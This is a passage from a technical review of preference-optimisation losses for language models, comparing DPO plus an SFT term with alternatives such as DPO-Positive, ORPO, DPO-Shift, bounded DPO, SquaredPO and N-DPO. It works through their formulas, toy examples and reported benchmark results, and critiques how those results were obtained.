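An SFT term pushes up the probability of every chosen response with the same weight, including those that were not losing probability. Other losses act more selectively, or push less hard against the rejected response. Policies A and B from the first section can be used to test these losses. Both policies have a DPO loss of 0.554, but relative to the reference model, A raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected response by 2, while B lowers them by 4 and 7 respectively. A loss that keeps chosen responses likely should be lower for A than for B.

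A new loss should also do better than DPO plus an SFT term with a well-chosen lambda, which takes little extra training time. *Rethinking DPO* reports that the SFT term added two minutes to a run of about six hours on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. However, several of the proposals below have been compared only with plain DPO.

### Losses with imitation built in

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in 2024, in the paper on their Smaug models. It adds a penalty inside the DPO loss:

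$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_w))\,]\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Otherwise, it grows by lambda for every unit that the response's log-probability falls below its value under the reference model. With lambda set to 5, as in the original work, policy A's loss stays at 0.554 and policy B's rises to 1.868.

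While the penalty is active, the upward push on the chosen response is six times the downward push on the rejected one. This ratio stays the same as the margin grows, so a pair never becomes an ordinary SFT example. But the penalty vanishes once the chosen response returns to its reference probability, and DPO can then push it down again. One would expect some chosen responses to hover around their starting probability. One did in a toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO*, with four prompts and four responses to each, but in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, chosen responses became more likely.

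The penalty also does not set a strict lower limit on the chosen response's probability. A policy can offset the penalty by lowering the rejected response's log-probability by more than six units for each unit the chosen one loses. The loss therefore still reaches its minimum when the rejected response has probability zero and the chosen one has any positive probability.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues developed for machine translation in 2024, drops the reference model and adds a full SFT loss:

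$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In CPO, the SFT term is always active. The preference term has a weight of at most beta, so if beta is 0.1 and both terms use summed log-probabilities, the upward push on the preferred response is always at least 11 times the downward push on the rejected one. Length also matters more without a reference model. If the rejected response is 100 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-probability by one, the margin starts near 100. The preference term then contributes almost nothing, and training on the pair is almost the same as SFT on the preferred response from the first step. A comparison of CPO with plain DPO changes both the reference model and the SFT term, so it cannot isolate the effect of either.

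Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), starts from SFT and adds a preference loss on odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and the SFT loss is an average per token. Lambda weights the preference loss here, but the SFT loss elsewhere. If both responses start with $P$ at 0.5 and lambda is 0.1, the upward push on the preferred response is again 11 times the downward push on the rejected one. ORPO is therefore close to SFT with a mild correction, and it is designed to need neither a separate SFT stage nor a reference model.

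*Rethinking DPO* compared some of these losses on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.25% with DPO, 25.81% with ORPO, 25.95% with DPO plus an SFT term and 26.46% with DPO-Positive. A score of 26% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and each configuration had a single run, so these results do not establish a ranking.

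### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Displacement comes from the push against the rejected response, so another remedy is to reduce that push. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(y_w) - f\,\rho(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Any such factor breaks DPO's invariance. If both log-probabilities fall by one unit, the bracket shrinks by $1-f$, so the loss rises. With $f$ at 0.5, policy A has a loss of 0.598 and policy B has a loss of 0.718. The factor applies to every pair at every step, and the upward push on the chosen response is always $1/f$ times the downward push on the rejected one. In the numerical example in the section on displacement, the inner product of the gradients was 1.2 times the squared length of $g_+$, so any $f$ below 0.83 would stop the chosen response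 from losing probability.

The cost is a smaller margin. Compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the two quantities by amounts proportional to

$$\text{chosen: } (1-f)\,\langle g_+, g_-\rangle, \qquad \text{margin: } (1-f)\,\big(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \|g_-\|^2\big)$$

Yang and colleagues measured both on UltraFeedback test pairs, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT. The first was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%. So on most pairs the factor helps the chosen response but slows the growth of the margin. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the factor hurts the chosen response, because the push against the rejected response was helping the chosen one.

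They also tried $f$ at 1.05, and the model soon produced unreadable text. This happened because, when $f$ is above 1, lowering both log-probabilities together keeps reducing the loss without limit.

The main ablation covered Llama 3 and Qwen 2, each trained with ten fixed values of $f$ and six schedules that changed $f$ during training. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen. Llama scored 6.513 with DPO, 6.738 with $f$ at 0.9 and 6.444 with $f$ at 0.95. That drop of 0.29 between neighbouring settings is larger than the best gain over DPO, so much of the variation may be noise. Low values of $f$ did consistently worse, and Llama scored 6.118 at 0.5.

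The effect on likelihood is much clearer. With $f$ at 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses (the inverse of the geometric mean token probability) was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Yang and colleagues compared their method only with plain DPO, saying that many variants show no clear advantage over it and that they lacked the resources for further runs. It is still unknown whether a small SFT term would have achieved the same likelihood with a smaller loss of margin.

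Bounded DPO, the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability under the policy with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\lambda \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

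Lambda is now the policy's share of the mixture. When lambda is 0.5, even a rejected response with probability zero adds only 0.69 to the bracket, and any further increase has to come from the chosen response. Policy A's loss is 0.618, and policy B's is 0.872, which is higher than at the start of training. If training on a single pair never raises the loss, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, or half of it when lambda is 0.5. The guarantee is weaker over a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

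At the first step, the push against the rejected response is half as strong as the push towards the chosen one, as in DPO-Shift with $f$ at 0.5. Once the rejected log-probability has fallen by 2, a tiny change for a response of several hundred tokens, the downward push is only 12% as strong as the upward one. Training then mostly imitates the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more likely. This would explain why the SFT loss fell steadily during bounded DPO training, although the bounded DPO loss contains no SFT term.

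In the ablation, bounded DPO beat DPO on both IFEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at every value of lambda tried. A lambda of 0.5 did best overall.

### The case against the SFT term

*Rethinking DPO* gives the fullest published argument for replacing the SFT term. It objects mainly that the term is too sensitive to its weight. It supports this with contour maps of the combined loss against the probabilities of the two responses, for a reference model that gives them 0.4 and 0.1. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the maps look like that of plain DPO, where the loss is lowest wherever the rejected response's probability is near zero. At a weight of 1, the loss decreases as the chosen response becomes more likely, which is the intended effect. At 10, the SFT loss dominates and pulls the model far from the reference.

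In DPO's gradient, the weight on the chosen response cannot exceed beta, which is commonly set to 0.1. An added SFT loss with the common weight of 1 therefore has a gradient at least ten times as strong on that response if the loss is summed over tokens. If the loss is averaged over tokens instead, its gradient starts out much weaker than DPO's for a response of ordinary length.

To show the damage, the researchers trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With the SFT term at weight 1, the chosen responses approached probability 1 and the rejected ones approached 0. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 347, compared with 372 for DPO, 240 for DPO-Positive and 177 for bounded DPO. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model trained with the SFT term wrote an endless chain of fractions, while the bounded DPO model arrived at 3 and −3. The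 run was deliberately extreme, with a learning rate 50 to 100 times that of the main experiments, which made three passes over UltraFeedback or one over UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems.

| Test | DPO | DPO + SFT term | DPO-Positive | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, 7 billion parameters | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
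| GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO scores highest in every row. Adding the SFT term to plain DPO improves IFEval scores at both model sizes, but by less than the standard error, and slightly lowers GSM8K scores. The researchers chose the best learning rate and number of passes for each method, and they varied lambda for bounded DPO on the same two benchmarks, but they kept the SFT weight at 1 in every run. The contour maps indicate that the method depends heavily on this weight, which makes tuning it especially important, but no training runs tested other values. The table therefore shows only that bounded DPO did better than one untuned setting of the SFT term.

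### A different divergence

The 2026 proposals give different explanations for why preferred responses become less likely. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the KL penalty behind DPO. This penalty is a special case of the f-divergence $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, with $f(t) = t\log t$. Repeating the DPO derivation with a general $f$ replaces DPO's log-ratio with the slope $f'$. The derivation works as long as the slope goes to minus infinity when $t$ approaches zero, even if $f$ is not convex.

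Their test for displacement rests on an ambiguity in the DPO loss. An objective that penalises changes only to the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss on pairs. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as theirs, the best policy for that objective gives each dataset response at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the point at which $f$ is lowest. For DPO $c$ is 0.37, and for the χPO loss of the previous section it is 0.57. Pipano and colleagues therefore propose $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, for which $c$ is 1. Since $c$ sets an upper limit, a value of 1 only allows the chosen response to keep its probability. They accordingly call the condition necessary and do not claim that it is sufficient. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

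$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(y_w)\,e^{-\rho(y_w)} - \rho(y_l)\,e^{-\rho(y_l)}\,]\big)$$

They interpret SquaredPO as DPO with a beta that adapts to each response. When the chosen response loses probability, its beta rises, which pushes the probability back up. But the rejected response's beta also rises as it loses probability, and it usually loses more. With a beta of 0.1, SquaredPO's loss is 0.199 for policy A and practically zero for policy B, so the wrong policy has the lower loss.

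Displacement may be limited in practice because training on a pair soon stops. With the paper's beta of 0.01, a fall of 6 in the rejected log-probability makes the scaled margin about 24, which leaves a negligible gradient. DPO would need an unscaled margin of about 2,400 to reach the same point. The chosen response's probability also has little room to rise, because its contribution to the bracket peaks when the response is $e$ times as likely as under the reference model, and beyond that point the loss pushes the probability back down.

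Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries for four epochs (passes through the data), using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model. They tracked the probability of individual chosen responses, which earlier work had not done. Of the chosen responses that had lost probability after the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, 4.21% did. The DPO figure depends heavily on the setting. In Qwen2-0.5B trained on UltraFeedback, it was 35.57%, compared with 1.64% for SquaredPO.

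The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those of the model before training.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoids DPO's decline, but it also stays close to 50%, which fits a loss that soon stops changing the model. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the three methods scored about the same after one epoch. The beta and learning rate were standard for DPO, so tuning them might help SquaredPO. None of the runs included an SFT term. Stopping DPO after one epoch would also have avoided the decline.

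### An SFT term among other parts

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, keep the SFT term and replace the DPO loss around it. With $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ for the average log-probability per token of the two responses and $\Delta$ for their difference, the loss is

$$-\lambda_w \bar\ell_w + \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\big[\text{softplus}(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta)^p\big] + \lambda_d \max(0, m_h - \Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

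The first part is the SFT term. The middle part keeps the tokens of the rejected response from becoming very unlikely. Softplus is a smooth version of $\max(0, z)$, so with $\delta$ at 1.25 the penalty becomes large only when a token's probability falls well below about 0.29. The last part pushes the two responses apart until $\Delta$ reaches a hard margin $m_h$ of 1.5, and then stops completely. Policies A and B have the same margin, so they differ only in the first two parts, both of which favour A.

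With $\lambda_w$ at 0.1, the SFT term is initially a small correction. When the two averages are equal, it adds about 8% to the margin part's upward push. Once a pair has reached the hard margin, only the SFT term and the protection for rejected tokens still act.

The ablation removed one part at a time from training runs on Gemma3-4B. The table includes scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's.

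| Loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the SFT term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without protection for rejected tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 5.15 | 11.8 |

Removing the SFT term lowers SLIME's MT-Bench score more than removing any other part, and leaves it barely ahead of DPO. On Arena-Hard the drops range from 0.7 to 2.0 points, and each score has an error range of about one point either way, so the smaller drops could be noise. This is reasonable evidence for the SFT term but much weaker evidence for the other parts, because Afanasyev and Iov never ran DPO with an SFT term. They compared SLIME only with DPO and SimPO, a loss without a reference model that uses the average log-probability per token as its reward. They kept each baseline's settings fixed across models.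 With Gemma, SimPO scored 0.7 on Arena-Hard, while the SFT model it started from scored 7.6, which suggests that SimPO's settings were poor. With Llama3.2-3B, DPO beat SLIME on Arena-Hard by 11.1 to 9.7.

### Holding the pair's total steady

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, a paper at the ICML conference, penalise any change in the combined probability of the two responses:

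$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bar marks the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Adding this penalty to a length-normalised DPO loss gives N-DPO. If the total for the two responses has fallen, the penalty pushes both up, and if it has risen, the penalty pushes both down. Suppose policies A and B each have ten-token responses. A has lowered the total by about 5%, for a penalty of 0.002λ, while B has lowered it by 42%, for a penalty of 0.298λ. Since DPO drives the rejected response down, the chosen one has to rise to keep the total steady. Once it has, the penalty stops pushing, whereas an SFT term would keep pushing the chosen response up.

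The reason for keeping the sum of the pair's geometric means steady is that any probability the pair loses goes to unseen responses. But geometric means are not probabilities of whole responses and don't sum to one, so keeping their sum steady doesn't guarantee that the total probability of other responses stays the same.

Im and colleagues also found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall in a response was typically around 10. A few tokens can therefore account for much of the lost likelihood, which may be why answers improve even though chosen responses become less likely. N-DPO mainly reduced these extreme falls and had much the same effect as DPO on the other tokens. Setting lambda to zero, which leaves only the length normalisation, gave worse AlpacaEval results.

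N-DPO was compared with an SFT term and with DPO-Positive by training three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for answer length, and in brackets the average change in points on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO + SFT term | DPO-Positive | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 (−2.8) | 20.1 (+3.9) | 18.2 (+0.8) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
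| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 (−3.3) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 25.0 (+3.0) |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 (−1.6) | 2.7 (−4.9) | 4.4 (+1.3) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

These are the worst results for the SFT term in this section, but they are a poor test of it. Im and colleagues selected settings by win rate on AlpacaEval 1, an older version of the benchmark, where the Llama model scored 90.0 before training, 91.7 with DPO and 76.4 with DPO plus the SFT term. As the SFT weight approaches zero, the combined loss becomes plain DPO, so a search that included small enough weights should have found a setting that scored about 91.7. The SFT term evidently overwhelmed the preference signal, because the Llama model trained with it gave the chosen response a higher length-normalised reward than the rejected one in only 38% of UltraFeedback test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

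Even so, training Mistral with the SFT term raised its score on the knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.9 points, the largest gain of any method, and also improved its AlpacaEval 2 score. N-DPO gained more on AlpacaEval 2 but lost a point on the other tests. For Mistral, the choice between the two depends on which of these abilities matters more to the developer.

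## Experiments with and without the SFT term

Several experiments in the previous section compared a new loss with an SFT term whose weight was untuned or clearly too high. A fairer test trains the same model twice on the same preference pairs, once with plain DPO and once with the SFT term added, and scores both models' answers. In such tests, adding the SFT term has raised accuracy by up to 11 points on problems with checkable answers. In open-ended chat it has raised scores by a few points at most, and setting its weight too high has lowered them by much more.

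### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang and colleagues report the largest gain, from a method meant to improve step-by-step reasoning. Repeated rounds of preference training had improved chat models, but had done little for reasoning and sometimes made it worse. In their method, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (Iterative RPO), a model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the model trains on the results. This cycle is repeated several times. They applied it to Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, using only the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.

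In each round, the model writes 30 solutions to every problem, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one. Pang and colleagues then form ten preference pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. They add the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones, so they can form pairs even for problems the model never solves. They form no pairs for problems on which the model makes no mistakes. This yields 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

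The loss is DPO plus the per-token SFT term described earlier, with a weight of 1. Training starts from the model that wrote the solutions, which also serves as the reference. The trained model then writes new solutions to the same problems for the next round. In rounds 3 and 4, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, which makes the model's choices more random, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions.

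They ran the same procedure on the test sets of ARC-Challenge (1,172 multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). The table gives the percentage of test problems solved when the model gives one answer per problem.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
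| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with SFT term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 26 points over the four rounds, but the gain per round shrank from 17.5 points to 0.5. Fresh solutions helped more than extra pairs did. Doubling the number of pairs in round 1 gave 74.8%, whereas a second round gave 78.0%.

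Some of the improvement is probably greater consistency. Before training, the model got 70.7% of GSM8K problems right when it answered each one 32 times and its most common answer counted. After training, it got 81.6% with a single answer and 88.7% with the same voting, so training added 26 points without voting and 18 with it. The trained model's single answers were still more accurate than the untrained model's voted answers, by 10.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH.

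ARC-Challenge is a harder case for the method, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Some solutions that reach the correct answer must therefore contain bad reasoning, which the SFT term trains the model to copy. Accuracy still rose. As the model made fewer mistakes, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in round 1 to 11,000 in round 2 and 5,000 in round 3.

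### What SFT and DPO contributed

The rows for round 1 and above are a controlled comparison because they all use the same set of model-written solutions. Adding the SFT term to DPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1%. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 11.3-point gap is far too large to be chance. The 5.3-point gap on MATH is just as clear, but the 2.0-point gap on ARC-Challenge could be chance.

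The combined loss gains roughly the sum of what SFT and DPO gain separately. On ARC-Challenge, SFT alone gained 2.0 points, DPO alone gained 5.0 and the combined loss gained 7.0. On GSM8K, the separate gains sum to 15.8 points and the combined loss gained 17.5. On MATH, where DPO alone gained nothing, the separate gains sum to 4.2 points and the combined loss gained 5.2. A simple reading is that the model learns different things from imitating correct solutions and from contrasting them with wrong ones, and that the combined loss keeps both.

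Running DPO after SFT lowered the SFT model's score from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH, where it ended below its score before either stage. Training with the combined loss reached 73.1% on GSM8K whether or not it started from the SFT model. In this setting, the SFT term gave a benefit that a preceding SFT stage could not, and it made that stage unnecessary.

Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the training solutions. On GSM8K, plain DPO made correct solutions less likely, especially when it started from the SFT model, and the combined loss made them more likely. The margin between correct and wrong solutions grew in all of these runs. SFT alone raised the log-probabilities of wrong solutions almost as much as those of correct ones, although its training data contained no wrong solutions. One would expect this, because the two kinds of solution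 share so much text and SFT has no term that makes wrong ones less likely.

These curves suggest that likelihood displacement limited plain DPO's performance on GSM8K. Displacement cannot be the whole explanation, because on MATH plain DPO made correct solutions slightly more likely and accuracy still did not improve.

The ablations cover only round 1, so nobody knows how far four rounds of plain DPO would have got, or how much of the 26-point gain came from the SFT term. Pang and colleagues tried four weights for the term and four values of beta, but describe no separate hyperparameter search for plain DPO. They also caution that the term may be unnecessary when other models wrote the responses, since in their method both responses in a pair start out fairly likely.

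The base model is weak by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model has a tenth of the parameters but scored 94.4 on MATH before preference training. The gain also does not appear in every comparison. In the *Rethinking DPO* runs, the SFT term slightly lowered a small Qwen model's GSM8K score.

### Maths and coding after general preference training

The pairs in Iterative RPO came from the same kind of problem as the test, whereas Liu and colleagues tested reasoning after training on a general mixture of preferences. They trained Gemma 7B, after SFT, for two passes on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, which combines several public preference datasets. At a batch size of 128, this is only about 100 training steps. For these runs they averaged the SFT loss over tokens and gave it a weight of 0.2.

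The table also includes the released Zephyr model, which its developers trained with DPO from the same starting point and on the same data. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and its "Plus" version runs more tests on each program.

| Test | Before | DPO | DPO with SFT term | Released Zephyr (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 47.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
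| ARC-Challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 |
| MBPP | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 44.7 |

The model did better with the SFT term than with plain DPO on GSM8K, ARC-Easy and MBPP Plus, equally well on MBPP and 0.2 points worse on ARC-Challenge. The 2.4-point gain on MBPP Plus is nine programs out of 378. The last column indicates how much two DPO runs can differ. The released model beat Liu and colleagues' own DPO run by 2.0 points on GSM8K, so the gain from the SFT term is 4.6 points over their run but 2.6 over the released model.

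The training table lists a setting of 0.5 under the name "eta", which is probably beta. If so, the SFT term initially pushed up the probability of a 300-token chosen response about 0.3% as strongly as the DPO term did. A gain of 4.6 points from such a small change needs to be confirmed with repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

### Chat benchmarks and the Zephyr models

Chat answers have no answer key, so researchers usually have a strong model judge them. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo answers 805 questions and compares each of its answers with the tested model's. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. Because judges tend to favour long answers, researchers also report a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for length statistically. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it has 500 technical questions and compares the tested model's answers with those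 of an older GPT-4. MT-Bench scores are ratings from 1 to 10.

All of these scores are noisy. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 1.4 points for AlpacaEval 2 win rates, depending on the model. A 2-point difference between two models may therefore be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues compared DPO with and without the SFT term on Mistral 7B after SFT, which they trained on UltraFeedback, and on the Gemma model, again trained on the Argilla mixture. In both comparisons, they kept all other settings the same and gave the SFT term their very small weight, which at first adds only 1% to the upward push.

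| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral after SFT | 5.09 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| with DPO | 7.28 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| with DPO and SFT term | 7.38 | 23.3 | 21.0 |
| Released Zephyr (DPO) | 7.20 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| Gemma after SFT | 7.27 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| with DPO | 7.69 | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| with DPO and SFT term | 7.92 | 15.5 | 13.9 |
| Released Zephyr (DPO) | 7.72 | 14.8 | 12.1 |

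The SFT term improved every score, but most of the gains were small. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral model gained 2.1 points with length control and 3.7 without, and the Gemma model gained less than 0.2 on both measures. The DPO settings mattered more. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model with plain DPO beat the released Zephyr by 8.0 points, nearly four times the 2.1 points the SFT term added.

They also had GPT-4 compare the models directly on held-out prompts from the training datasets. The model with the SFT term beat the DPO model in 56% of comparisons for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons and has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is clearly different from an even split. Direct comparisons on the benchmark prompts also favoured the model with the SFT term, which won 57.8% for Mistral on MT-Bench and 52.0% for Gemma on AlpacaEval 2.

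### A sweep of five weights

The runs on Mistral and Gemma used a single weight for the SFT term. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), Yuan and colleagues tried five weights on Llama-3-8B, which they first fine-tuned on 200,000 chat dialogues and then trained on UltraFeedback. The comparison below uses the best of the five, 0.03.

They wanted to show that their own method, HyPO, does more than this simple addition to DPO. HyPO changes DPO only on pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. On those pairs it replaces the negative reference margin with zero, so the training signal stays strong until the policy itself ranks the two responses correctly.

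| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

The last column gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model assigns the chosen response the higher probability. The version of HyPO shown here is the basic one. With a better reference model and an extra required margin, HyPO's length-controlled win rate reached 34.7%.

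Even the 1.8-point gain from the SFT term may overstate its effect, because Yuan and colleagues chose the best of the five weights by AlpacaEval 2 score and then reported that same score. If the weight made no difference and each run had an independent error of 1.1 points, the best of five runs would still score about 1.3 points above the average. The term did not change the raw win rate and barely improved the ranking of pairs. The small ranking improvement fits the gradient analysis, because raising the probability of chosen responses also raises that of similar rejected ones. HyPO's 6.6-point advantage in raw win rate is much harder to attribute to chance, although that comparison also comes from the researchers who proposed the method.

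Results also differ between research groups. Meng and colleagues trained the same base model with DPO on the same two datasets and measured a length-controlled win rate of 18.2%, compared with 24.3%. This 6.1-point gap between two implementations of DPO is more than three times the gain from the SFT term, so only comparisons within a single group are very informative.

Small weights on the SFT term have thus produced small gains, but large ones can sharply reduce performance. In the N-DPO experiments of the previous section, adding the SFT term lowered a Llama model's win rate from 21.7% with plain DPO to 4.1%.

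### The same models on maths and on chat

Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper is useful here mainly for its baselines, which cover many preference losses tested on both chat and school mathematics. Four of those losses contain an SFT term: CPO and ORPO, described in the previous section, and RRHF and SLiC-HF. The last two add a ranking loss that becomes zero once the chosen response is far enough ahead of the rejected one. RRHF measures this lead in average log-probability per token.

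The experiments used four starting models. The two "Base" models had gone through SFT on public chat data and were then trained on UltraFeedback pairs from other models. The two "Instruct" models were the developers' own chat releases. Each wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate model selected the best and the worst as a pair. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, followed by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

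| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 / 8.4 | 40.5 / 17.1 | 46.3 / 6.2 | 68.7 / 26.0 |
| DPO | 21.8 / 15.1 | 40.3 / 26.8 | 38.7 / 18.2 | 49.8 / 40.3 |
| RRHF | 4.8 / 11.6 | 37.8 / 25.3 | 44.3 / 10.8 | 66.1 / 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 / 10.9 | 39.7 / 24.1 | 48.8 / 12.1 | 66.6 / 26.9 |
| CPO | 33.1 / 9.8 | 38.7 / 23.8 | 46.9 / 12.3 | 67.4 / 28.9 |
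| ORPO | 42.2 / 14.7 | 36.9 / 24.5 | 50.0 / 12.2 | 64.6 / 28.5 |

DPO has a higher win rate than the losses with an SFT term in all 16 comparisons, but a lower GSM8K score in 11 of them. The contrast is sharpest for Llama-3-Instruct. DPO raised its win rate by 14.3 points and lowered its GSM8K score by 18.9, while the other four losses raised its win rate by 0.9 to 5.3 points and lowered its GSM8K score by 1.3 to 4.1.

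The Arena-Hard results partly break this pattern. All four losses with an SFT term beat DPO on Mistral-Instruct, scoring between 18.1 and 22.6 against DPO's 16.3, but DPO led on the other three models.

Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT loss helps it preserve mathematical ability. This is plausible for the Base models, whose GSM8K scores improved with ORPO, but each Instruct model lost about 4 points. Something other than an SFT term can also help. KTO has no SFT term and learns from single responses marked good or bad, yet it brought Mistral-Base to 38.5% on GSM8K, far above DPO. RRHF has an SFT term but reduced the same model to 4.8%.

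The table is not a controlled test of the SFT term, because these four losses also drop DPO's reference model and most of them rank responses differently. They also weight imitation heavily. Meng and colleagues fixed CPO's SFT weight at 1 and tried nothing below 0.1 for RRHF or SLiC-HF. Unsurprisingly, the trained models stay close to where they started in both mathematics and chat. The table does not show the effect of adding an SFT term with a small weight to DPO.

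Meng and colleagues provide a closer comparison for CPO, because they tested SimPO without length normalisation. This version is close to CPO without its SFT term, except that it requires a margin between the two responses. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.9% with Mistral-Base and 19.1% with Mistral-Instruct. CPO with the SFT term scored 9.8% and 23.8%, slightly worse on the first model and better on the second. Both methods were well below full SimPO, which scored 21.5% and 32.1%.

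### Do likelier chosen responses mean better answers?

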